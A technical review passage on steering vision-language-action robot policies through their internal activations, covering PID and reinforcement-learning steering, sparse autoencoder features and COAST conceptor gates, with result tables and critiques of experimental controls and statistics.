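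The other version uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that sets a separate strength for each neuron. The reward combines the height or speed with task success. Babu and colleagues train one network per task, starting from the PID controller's output. The table shows their OpenVLA results averaged over the four LIBERO suites, with 20 rollouts for each of the 40 tasks.

| Method | Mean height (m) | Success, height test | Mean speed (cm/s) | Success, speed test |
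|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.792 | 71.4% | 14.2 | 71.4% |
| Fixed strength 5 | 0.791 | 70.8% | 14.4 | 71.6% |
| Fixed strength 10 | 0.790 | 71.3% | 14.1 | 57.9% |
| Fixed strength 20 | 0.756 | 27.4% | 12.3 | 1.9% |
| PID | 0.791 | 71.0% | 14.3 | 72.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.787 | 73.9% | 14.2 | 76.1% |

Feedback preserved task success but hardly changed the mean height or speed. The strongest fixed edit lowered the mean height in all four suites, so individual rollouts in which the arm rose don't represent the average effect.

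The choice of neurons may explain this. Babu and colleagues searched for neurons related to the words "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", and kept the ten with the clearest labels. The PID controller applies the same strength to all ten, so it may strengthen "down" neurons as well as "up" ones when the hand is too low.

Another measure, the area above a threshold, sums the hand's height above a chosen level over the episode. It makes fixed steering look more effective, but it also grows when a failed episode runs longer. In X-VLA, steering at a fixed strength of 20 raised this area from 162 to 627, while the mean height fell from 1.04 to 1.02 m and the success rate fell from 59 to 25 per cent.

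The controllers may have preserved success only because they steered weakly. In the example above, the PID strength is close to 5, and a fixed strength of 5 did no harm on average either. Comparing each controller with a fixed edit at its average strength would show whether feedback itself helps. The higher success with reinforcement learning could also come from the task reward, so a second control would be to train the same network without any reward for height or speed.

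The speed results on simulated BridgeData V2 tasks are more encouraging. Reinforcement learning raised the mean speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and success from 40 to 48.9 per cent. A fixed steering strength of 20 gave 25.2 cm/s but only 14.9 per cent success. The natural comparison would be to multiply the commanded displacements by 1.26, which aims for the same speed increase as reinforcement learning achieved.

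### When the direction depends on the state and the action

In a language model, one fixed direction can often represent a concept such as French or English. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that one fixed direction is not enough for physical quantities, because the same action can have opposite effects in different states.

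Their simplest example is a vehicle whose sideways speed is its heading θ times its forward speed. Driving forward by 1 m moves it 0.1 m to the left if θ is 0.1, and 0.1 m to the right if θ is −0.1. An edit that makes the policy drive further can therefore shift the vehicle left or right, depending on its heading. The order of actions also matters. Starting from θ = 0, turning by 0.2 and then driving 1 m moves the vehicle 0.2 m sideways, but driving first and then turning leaves its sideways position unchanged.

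The theory describes an action sequence by its signature, a list of integrals. The first-level terms measure how much of each command the sequence contains, and the second-level terms measure how much of one command comes before another. For the vehicle, the final sideways position is exactly

starting position + θ × (distance driven) + (turning that comes before driving).

This is the dot product of a vector that depends on the state, (starting position, θ, 1), and a vector that depends on the actions. Jeong and colleagues prove that a formula of this form can approximate any finite set of smooth quantities as closely as desired, if the dynamics are smooth, the commands are bounded and the time horizon is short enough. The proof constructs a suitable representation but doesn't show that a trained VLA learns one. It also doesn't directly apply to grasping, because contact can change an object's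 motion abruptly. The representation can also be large. With seven action components plus time, each quantity requires 73 terms for two levels and 4,681 for four.

A second theorem concerns steering. It assumes an exact probe of this kind, and a random policy whose log-probabilities are linear in the signature. Steering then multiplies the probability of each action sequence by e^(αψ), where ψ is the resulting value of the quantity, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The average of ψ changes at the rate

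d(average ψ)/dα = variance of ψ.

A variance can't be negative, so increasing α never lowers the average. If two sequences are equally likely and give values of 0 and 1, α = 1 raises the average from 0.5 to 0.73. If every sequence gives the same value, the variance is zero and steering has no effect.

In a numerical test with 671 action sequences for the vehicle, the average sideways position was 0 at α = 0, 0.134 at α = 4 and 0.255 at α = 8, and it levelled off at 0.688 for large α. The simulated policy satisfies the theorem's assumptions by construction, so the test confirms the algebra.

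OpenVLA-OFT doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. It returns a single action chunk for each observation, so the variance in the theorem would be zero. The experiments on this policy therefore test a related method. Jeong and colleagues recorded 788 states from one LIBERO task with two mugs, and executed 32 candidate chunks from each of 404 states. A probe that wasn't given the chunk predicted the mugs' heights after execution with an R² of 0.64 for one mug and 0.62 for the other. A probe given both the activations and the chunk's signature reached 0.95 and 0.96.

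They conclude that the activations encode what an action will do to the objects. But a held mug moves with the hand, so the probe could also succeed by reading whether the gripper holds a mug and combining that with the action chunk.

For steering, they follow the gradient of the predicted quantity back through the final part of the network, which converts activations into actions. The table compares this direction with others of equal length. They took the median change over 20 held-out states as α went from −8 to 8 for each of seven heights and distances, and each row shows the lowest and highest of these medians.

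| Direction | Change in the intended direction (mm) |
|---|---|
| Gradient computed with the simulator | 9.0 to 12.9 |
| Gradient through the probe and action output | 8.9 to 12.9 |
| Action-dependent probe alone | 0.4 to 9.2 |
| Probe of the current value | −11.3 to 3.5 |
| Random | −1.8 to 0.6 |

Steering along the probe of the current value often moved the quantity the wrong way, possibly because activations indicating that the hand is already high lead the policy to lower it. Buurmeijer and colleagues' probes worked better as steering directions, but they were used to edit the backbone and, in the grasping and choice tasks, predicted what the robot would do later. A probe of future behaviour probably gives a better steering direction than a probe of the present state.

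The gradient method edits the last layer, just before the action output, so it mostly selects a different action. Changing the action chunk directly along the probe's gradient may have much the same effect, and would be a simpler baseline to test.

In a held-out episode, closed-loop steering had a modest effect, shifting the hand's path by a few centimetres without changing which object the policy approached. Jeong and colleagues recomputed the direction at each of six successive chunks, over 2.4 seconds. The hand ended 11.8 cm from the white mug without steering, 9 cm with a positive edit and 20 cm with a negative one. When they steered towards the other mug, the hand still headed for the white mug, but ended 24.1 cm from the other mug instead of 26.9 cm.

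## Steering with sparse autoencoder features and success subspaces

A probe or a difference of averages gives a direction only for a behaviour that someone has already labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions from the activations alone, and researchers work out afterwards what each one does. COAST, a related steering method, favours the directions along which activations vary when the policy succeeds, rather than looking for individual features.

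### A dictionary of features

A TopK sparse autoencoder turns an activation h into a list of feature activations z, then rebuilds h from that list:

z = TopK(W_enc·h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec.

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction dᵢ of one feature, so the reconstruction ĥ is a weighted sum of at most k directions plus a constant. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² over many recorded activations and needs no labels.

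Suppose an activation has two numbers, the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and k is 1. If the encoder uses the same directions and adds no constants, the activation (3.1, 3.9) produces feature values of 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98. TopK keeps only the largest, so the reconstruction is 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.99, 3.98). One feature describes the activation almost exactly, but the difference of (0.11, −0.08) is lost.

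The method assumes that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, with only a few of them active at once. Grant and colleagues use k = 64 and four or eight times as many features as dimensions. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, use only as many features as dimensions, because larger dictionaries contained many more features that never activated.

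### Matching features to concepts

The autoencoder doesn't name its features. Grant and colleagues score each feature against a concept, such as an object or a type of motion, with

score = d × f,

where d is the difference in the feature's average activation between tasks with and without the concept, in standard deviations, and f is the share of samples in which the feature is among the top k. If the averages are 2.0 and 0.5, the standard deviation is 1 and the feature is active in 40 per cent of samples, the score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. As with probes, a high score can reflect something else that those tasks share, such as the kitchen in which they take place.

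Swann and colleagues instead compare a feature's activation over time with the video. They call it interpretable if its activity lines up with the same visible event or scene, and 95 of 120 sampled features met this criterion. They then separate general features, such as one that activates at every grasp, from memorised ones tied to a particular scene or episode. A logistic regression makes this decision from four statistics. For the LIBERO models, it computes

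−4.20 + 1.89 × (activations per episode) + 1.80 × (share of episodes) + 0.52 × (peak activation) − 0.36 × (relative duration)

and converts the result into a probability. A feature that switches on twice per episode, appears in 90 per cent of episodes, peaks at 1 and lasts a tenth of the episode each time gets 0.84. One that switches on once, appears in 5 per cent of episodes, has the same peak and lasts 80 per cent of the episode gets 0.12.

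This classifier labelled 97.4 per cent of the features in π0.5's backbone as memorised after fine-tuning on LIBERO, and 89.2 per cent after fine-tuning on the more varied DROID dataset. It is plausible that more varied data leads to less memorisation, but the percentages are uncertain. Each dataset has its own version of the classifier, trained on 30 hand-labelled features, so the two figures use different boundaries for what counts as memorised. The people who labelled those features also consulted some of the same statistics the classifier uses and excluded ambiguous cases, which makes its near-perfect validation accuracy less impressive.

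Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, score each feature by how closely its activation around an event in the rollout matches a spike, a step up or a step down. To identify events, they find the fewest waypoints that reproduce the hand's path to within a set error, then group similar waypoints within each task by image, robot state and progress. A group counts as an event if it occurs in at least half of the task's episodes.

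The score doesn't depend on the feature's average level. A feature with activations of 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 around a grasp scores highly, while one that stays at 10 throughout scores zero. The method identifies events only from the hand's motion, so it can miss an object slipping from the gripper if the hand's path doesn't change.

### Scaling a feature or adding its direction

To suppress or amplify a feature, Jin and colleagues multiply its activation by α and add the resulting change to the original activation:

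h′ = h + (α − 1)·zᵢ·dᵢ.

If zᵢ is 3, α = 0 subtracts 3dᵢ, α = 1 changes nothing and α = 1.5 adds 1.5dᵢ. If the feature is inactive, α has no effect, so scaling can test a feature only when it is already active.

Swann and colleagues add α·dᵢ at every token position, regardless of the feature's current activation. This can introduce a feature where it is normally absent, but can also create feature combinations that never occur in ordinary operation.

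### Writing back the unedited reconstruction

Before editing a feature, the researcher should replace the activation h with its reconstruction ĥ, leave every feature unchanged and run complete rollouts. If the robot fails, the autoencoder has lost something the policy needs. A later edit made through the same reconstruction could then appear harmful even if changing the feature had no effect.

This check is needed even when an autoencoder explains most of the variance in the activations. When Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over its 50 action tokens before encoding them, the autoencoder explained over 95 per cent of the variance. Yet inserting it cut average success across the four LIBERO suites from 89.9 per cent to 3.3 per cent. Encoding each token separately gave 81 per cent, so averaging caused most of the loss.

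For example, suppose an activation component is −1 at the first action position, 0 at the second and 1 at the third. The average is 0, and an autoencoder can reproduce it perfectly. But writing 0 at all three positions removes the difference between the early and late parts of the movement, and a reconstruction score computed on the average does not measure that loss.

The table shows Grant and colleagues' success rates in per cent. The unmodified rates come from separate baseline runs and are averages over the four LIBERO suites.

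| Policy | Unmodified | Each token encoded separately | Average encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9 | 81 | 3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80 | 7 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 51 | 80 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9 | 80 | 83 |
| SmolVLA | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 |

Encoding tokens separately is clearly better for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT but worse for X-VLA, so researchers have to check this for each model, and probably for each layer.

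Another variant added a training penalty that made features change less between neighbouring timesteps, raising the similarity of neighbouring codes from 0.86 to 0.997. The autoencoder still explained at least 97 per cent of the variance in π0.5, X-VLA and GR00T. But features that hardly change over time can't distinguish the approach from the grasp, and success fell in every model.

Replacing the original activation h with the autoencoder's reconstruction discards whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. A residual write-back keeps that information because it only adds the change produced by the edit to h. With Jin and colleagues' residual formula, unedited features give exactly h, so the policy behaves normally however poor the autoencoder is. Checking that the policy behaves normally without edits is therefore informative only with full replacement.

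Grant and colleagues report that a residual write-back removes the collapse caused by averaging in OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T and X-VLA. This shows that the original activation contained something the averaged reconstruction lacked, but does not show that the autoencoder had captured it. Their account of GR00T and X-VLA is also inconsistent, because the rates in the table supposedly come from replacement, yet they show no collapse in either model.

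### Small errors and discrete actions

OpenVLA fails the reconstruction check much more severely than π0.5. Jin and colleagues ran ten rollouts per task at each layer. OpenVLA succeeded in 68.0 per cent of episodes without an autoencoder.

| OpenVLA layer | Variance explained | Success with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.1% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 24 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 31 | 99.5% | 34.8% |

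In π0.5, the success rate stayed at or above 95.8 per cent at all eight places tested in the backbone and action expert, compared with about 96.5 per cent normally.

Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenVLA's discrete action tokens. If the reconstruction error gave each of an action's seven tokens a 5 per cent chance of changing, about 30 per cent of actions (1 − 0.95⁷) would contain at least one changed token. A change to a neighbouring bin would hardly matter, but two distant bins can have nearly equal scores, and a tiny error can then switch the arm between moving and standing still. Failed rollouts usually ended in near-zero actions. Once the arm stopped, the next image was almost the same, so the policy kept the arm still.

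OpenVLA-OFT, which produces continuous actions, gives some support to this explanation because it kept 80 per cent success with its token-by-token autoencoder. However, discrete output may not be the only cause. The two studies trained different autoencoders, and only 3 per cent of the features in OpenVLA's dictionaries at layers 16 and 24 were in use.

π0.5 has another advantage in this test. Replacing one backbone layer leaves the keys and values of earlier layers intact, and the action expert can still read them. A reconstruction after layer 16 affects only what the expert reads at layer 17. Good performance there is weak evidence that the autoencoder preserves everything important.

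### Tests of necessity

An edit can support the conclusion that a feature is necessary for a behaviour, that it is sufficient to produce that behaviour, or merely that the edit improves task success.

A test of whether a feature is necessary should compare removing it with making equally large changes in other directions, and check whether unrelated behaviour remains intact. As with patching, a null result may mean only that other features carry the same information. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the concept and task combinations, which they attribute to this redundancy.

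A large drop in success after removing a feature can also be hard to interpret. At most layers of the action experts in π0.5 and GR00T, removing one feature lowered success by at least 50 percentage points in 40 per cent or more of combinations. Drops that large occurred in fewer than 10 per cent of combinations at almost every layer of OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and SmolVLA's expert. If removing a supposed "mug" feature stops the arm from doing anything, the feature may be necessary for any movement, and its label is then a poor guide to its role.

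Jin and colleagues compared four ways of choosing features to remove: by their match to events, by average activation near events, by average activation over the whole task, and at random from the other active features. They removed the top five features in OpenVLA and the top three in π0.5, one at a time. The table gives the average change in success, in percentage points, with ranges over four layers for π0.5.

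| Edited part | Event match | Active near events | Active during task | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5, backbone | −2.7 to −0.7 | −2.2 to 0.0 | −2.8 to −0.2 | −1.0 to −0.3 |
| π0.5, action expert | −96.4 to −81.2 | −96.4 to −96.2 | −96.4 to −96.2 | −23.4 to −0.7 |

The OpenVLA result is the best evidence for choosing features by event. Event-matched features had a larger effect than the most active ones, so high average activation can't explain their effect. Three of the five features accounted for nearly all the loss.

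In π0.5's expert, by contrast, removing any highly ranked feature stopped the policy. Removing a very active feature is a large edit, while a random feature may activate only occasionally, so random features don't provide a control of equal size. Jin and colleagues also ran edits of matched size along other directions, which is the more relevant comparison for this claim. They interpret the expert's collapse as broad sensitivity, not as evidence that the features represent particular events.

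In both OpenVLA and π0.5's expert, removing features chosen for their match to events in one task reduced success on other tasks nearly as much as on that task. These features may be necessary for manipulation in general, but this result doesn't show that they are specific to a grasp or a release.

Removing a single backbone feature from π0.5 had little effect, regardless of which ranking was used to select it. Other features could have compensated, and the expert could have read from unaffected layers. Removing several features together across neighbouring layers would better test whether the backbone needs the information.

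### Tests of sufficiency

In a test of sufficiency, the behaviour should be absent before the edit, and adding other directions of equal length shouldn't produce it. Swann and colleagues tested two features, each on three LIBERO tasks, by adding the feature at layer 5 of π0.5's backbone, starting at the tenth timestep.

The first feature normally activates when the hand is above an object before a grasp. Adding it throughout the episode made the arm approach the object and hover there without picking it up. The second feature normally activates while the robot carries an object to its destination. Adding it made the arm skip the grasp and go directly to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way.

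The effects are specific and match the features' labels. Two of the three tasks were the same for both features, yet the outcomes differed, which also makes general damage less likely to explain them. But the evidence is a set of example trajectories, without success counts or a comparison with random directions of equal size. It suggests that each feature can favour one phase of a movement, but not that it can reliably produce that phase in a new scene.

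Steering with an empty prompt can test whether a feature is enough to select an object without an instruction. Grant and colleagues briefly report that Swann and colleagues steered π0.5's choice of object this way on a DROID robot, but give no rates. Judging how strong such a result is requires knowing how often the arm chose each object before the edit. It also requires the same controls as for the choice between banana and fork, which are swapped positions and random edits.

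In a related test with stronger controls, Grant and colleagues gave the policy no instruction and edited the vision-language pathway at the instruction positions. The edits restored the choice of goal in four of five architectures, while random edits and edits for the wrong task didn't. The exception, OpenVLA-OFT, has no separate vision-language pathway. The result shows that an edit in this pathway can supply a missing goal, but it doesn't isolate one autoencoder feature as the cause.

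*Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, a 2025 workshop paper by Khan, Boskov and colleagues, used an autoencoder to steer a gripper in simulation. Grant and colleagues describe the autoencoder as trained on text. The method compares inputs that call for different actions, such as opening and closing the gripper, and builds a steering direction from the difference between their features. Swann and colleagues point out that this edit can combine many features. Success would therefore show that the combined direction can influence the gripper, but not that any one feature is sufficient. The appropriate control would be a random combination of the same number of features, scaled to the same length.

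Jin and colleagues tested a more gradual change, how high π0.5 lifts a bowl. For each of two tasks, they scaled six features at layer 5 of the action expert, three from their rankings and three chosen at random. At α = 1.5, scaling one feature raised the bowl by an average of 6.1 cm more, and scaling another raised it by an average of 7.2 cm more. The robot succeeded in all 30 trials with the first feature and all 20 with the second (95 per cent Wilson intervals 89 to 100 and 84 to 100 per cent).

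The changes are relative to unedited rollouts from the same starting states. The edits also preserved success, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. However, the task already required the robot to lift the bowl, so the experiment shows that the features can increase a lift, not that they can create one. The first feature came from the random group, which suggests that the event ranking wasn't especially good at finding features that affect height. Testing the two selected features on new tasks would reduce the risk that their apparent effects came from picking the best of those tried.

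Jin and colleagues ran π0.5 on a physical arm and instructed it to approach either a red or a yellow packet of chips, with the packets in different arrangements. The more strongly they suppressed a selected feature at expert layer 17, the farther the hand ended up from the requested packet. The effect was less regular at earlier layers. The arm didn't reliably approach the other packet instead, so the feature affected the reach but didn't control the choice of colour.

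### A filter for successful activations

COAST, the method of Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, uses many directions at once. The researcher collects activations from several rollouts, averages each over the action positions, subtracts the overall mean and computes the covariance matrix R. The conceptor, a matrix that keeps directions with high variance and weakens the others, is

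C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

It comes from minimising the error in reproducing the centred activations X plus a penalty on the size of C,

(1/N)‖X − XC‖² + α⁻²‖C‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives R(C − I) + α⁻²C = 0, which leads to the formula. Here α, called the aperture, controls how much the conceptor keeps, and isn't the steering strength. A direction in which R has eigenvalue λ is multiplied by

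λ/(λ + α⁻²).

With α = 1, the conceptor scales a direction with eigenvalue 4 by 4/5 = 0.8, and one with eigenvalue 0.1 by 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.09. With α = 10, the factors are 0.998 and 0.91, so the conceptor keeps almost all of both components.

Miao and colleagues fit one conceptor to successful rollouts, C⁺, and another to failures, C⁻. They then combine them as "success and not failure":

C = [(C⁺)⁻¹ + (I − C⁻)⁻¹ − I]⁻¹.

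Suppose the two conceptors have the same directions and α is 1. The table shows the result for four directions. The last column applies the gate

M = (1 − β)I + βC,  h′ = Mh,

with a steering strength β of 0.1.

| Variance in successes | Variance in failures | Combined factor | Factor after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.974 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.919 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.909 |
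| 0.1 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.907 |

The gate shrinks every direction, but it has the least effect on those that vary mainly in successful rollouts. At β = 0.1, the difference is about 7 per cent. COAST can use the same gate at every denoising step, a separate gate for each step, or a gate fitted only to successes.

The method compares how much activations vary, not their averages. If activations along a direction are always near 1 in successes and near −1 in failures, with the same small variation around each value, the two conceptors treat that direction identically, although a difference-of-averages method would detect it. Activations may also vary more in a successful rollout just because it includes a grasp and a placement that a failed rollout never reaches. Comparing activations from the same phase of the task would test this explanation.

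### Whether the gate improves success

Miao and colleagues collected 15 rollouts per task to fit the gates and choose their settings. They describe a separate test of 30 rollouts per task. The table gives average success in per cent. The SAE direction is their implementation of Khan and colleagues' approach. They used seven tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. Diffusion Policy has no vision-language backbone.

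| Policy and tasks | Unsteered | SAE direction | Difference of averages | COAST, successes only | COAST, one gate | COAST, gate per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO long | 43 | 60 | 47 | 63 | 76 | 80 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40 | 49 | 42 | 56 | 55 | 55 |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59 | 69 | 62 | 73 | 75 | 71 |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32 | 42 | 36 | 39 | 45 | 46 |

COAST has the highest average in every row. Contrasting successes with failures clearly helps on LIBERO, but for π0.5 on RoboCasa, fitting only successes does equally well. The LIBERO policy was an early checkpoint, taken after 2,000 of 30,000 training steps because the fully trained policy rarely failed, so its gain of 37 points doesn't predict the gain for a fully trained policy. The RoboCasa policies were fully trained.

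The size of the gains is also uncertain because it is unclear which rollouts produced the reported rates. All 30 COAST results for π0.5 on individual LIBERO tasks are multiples of 1/15. If each came from 30 trials, about half should fall between those values, such as 17 successes out of 30. For MetaWorld and RoboCasa, one appendix table labels the reported COAST rates as the best from a sweep of settings with 15 rollouts each, although other parts of the paper describe separate test rollouts.

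If the reported rates are the best from such a sweep, chance could explain much of the improvement. Suppose a policy truly succeeds 43 per cent of the time, and nine settings that have no effect are each tested over 15 trials. The best of the nine would average about 60 per cent. Testing the chosen setting once on a new set of starting states would remove this bias. A fair comparison would also need equally large searches for every method. In one comparison across the layers of Diffusion Policy, COAST had 12 settings per layer and the alternatives had two or three.

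The most useful control is a random gate, which shrinks the activations by the same set of factors as a conceptor but along random directions. For GR00T on RoboCasa, success was 59 per cent without steering, 75 per cent with COAST and 58 per cent with the random gate. For π0.5 on 26 MetaWorld tasks, the figures were 58, 80 and 55 per cent, in the same order. This is good evidence that the chosen directions matter.

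The results for individual tasks are less clear. On the ten MetaWorld tasks listed separately, the random gate raised average success from 36 to 61 per cent, while COAST reached 79 per cent. Some of the apparent gain on these tasks may therefore come from choosing the best setting, or from low baseline scores that would have risen on a second test. The difference of averages beat COAST's single gate on two of these tasks, although Miao and colleagues state that neither control won any.

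They also tested whether suppressing failure directions is enough to restore success. On four tasks where π0-FAST had failed all 16 attempts, the best settings gave success rates of 38, 12, 6 and 0 per cent. The first result suggests that suppressing these directions can sometimes bring out a behaviour that the policy already has. The third task had only one success in 16 attempts, which is too few to distinguish from a rare success without steering.

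Miao and colleagues report that a gate fitted to one task often helps another, especially when the two tasks' failures have similar activations. However, several of the reported gains are impossible given the stated baselines. For example, one LIBERO task is reported to start at 80 per cent success and gain 67 percentage points. Until these discrepancies are resolved, the transfer results are weak evidence of a shared cause of failure.

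The real-robot test used π0.5 without further fine-tuning on three tasks: opening a drawer, closing a microwave and putting a toy duck in a cabinet. With 15 trials per task, COAST raised average success by 40 percentage points. On the microwave task, a gate fitted with only one successful rollout achieved a 46 per cent success rate, or about seven of 15 trials (95 per cent interval, 25 to 70).

The experiment compared steered policies with unsteered ones, so it supports a practical improvement on these tasks but doesn't show that the success directions caused it. A random gate with the same factors would test that. Showing that the directions are necessary would require removing them from successful rollouts and, as a control, removing an equally large component elsewhere. Showing that they are sufficient would require the gate to restore success from states where the policy otherwise fails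 consistently.
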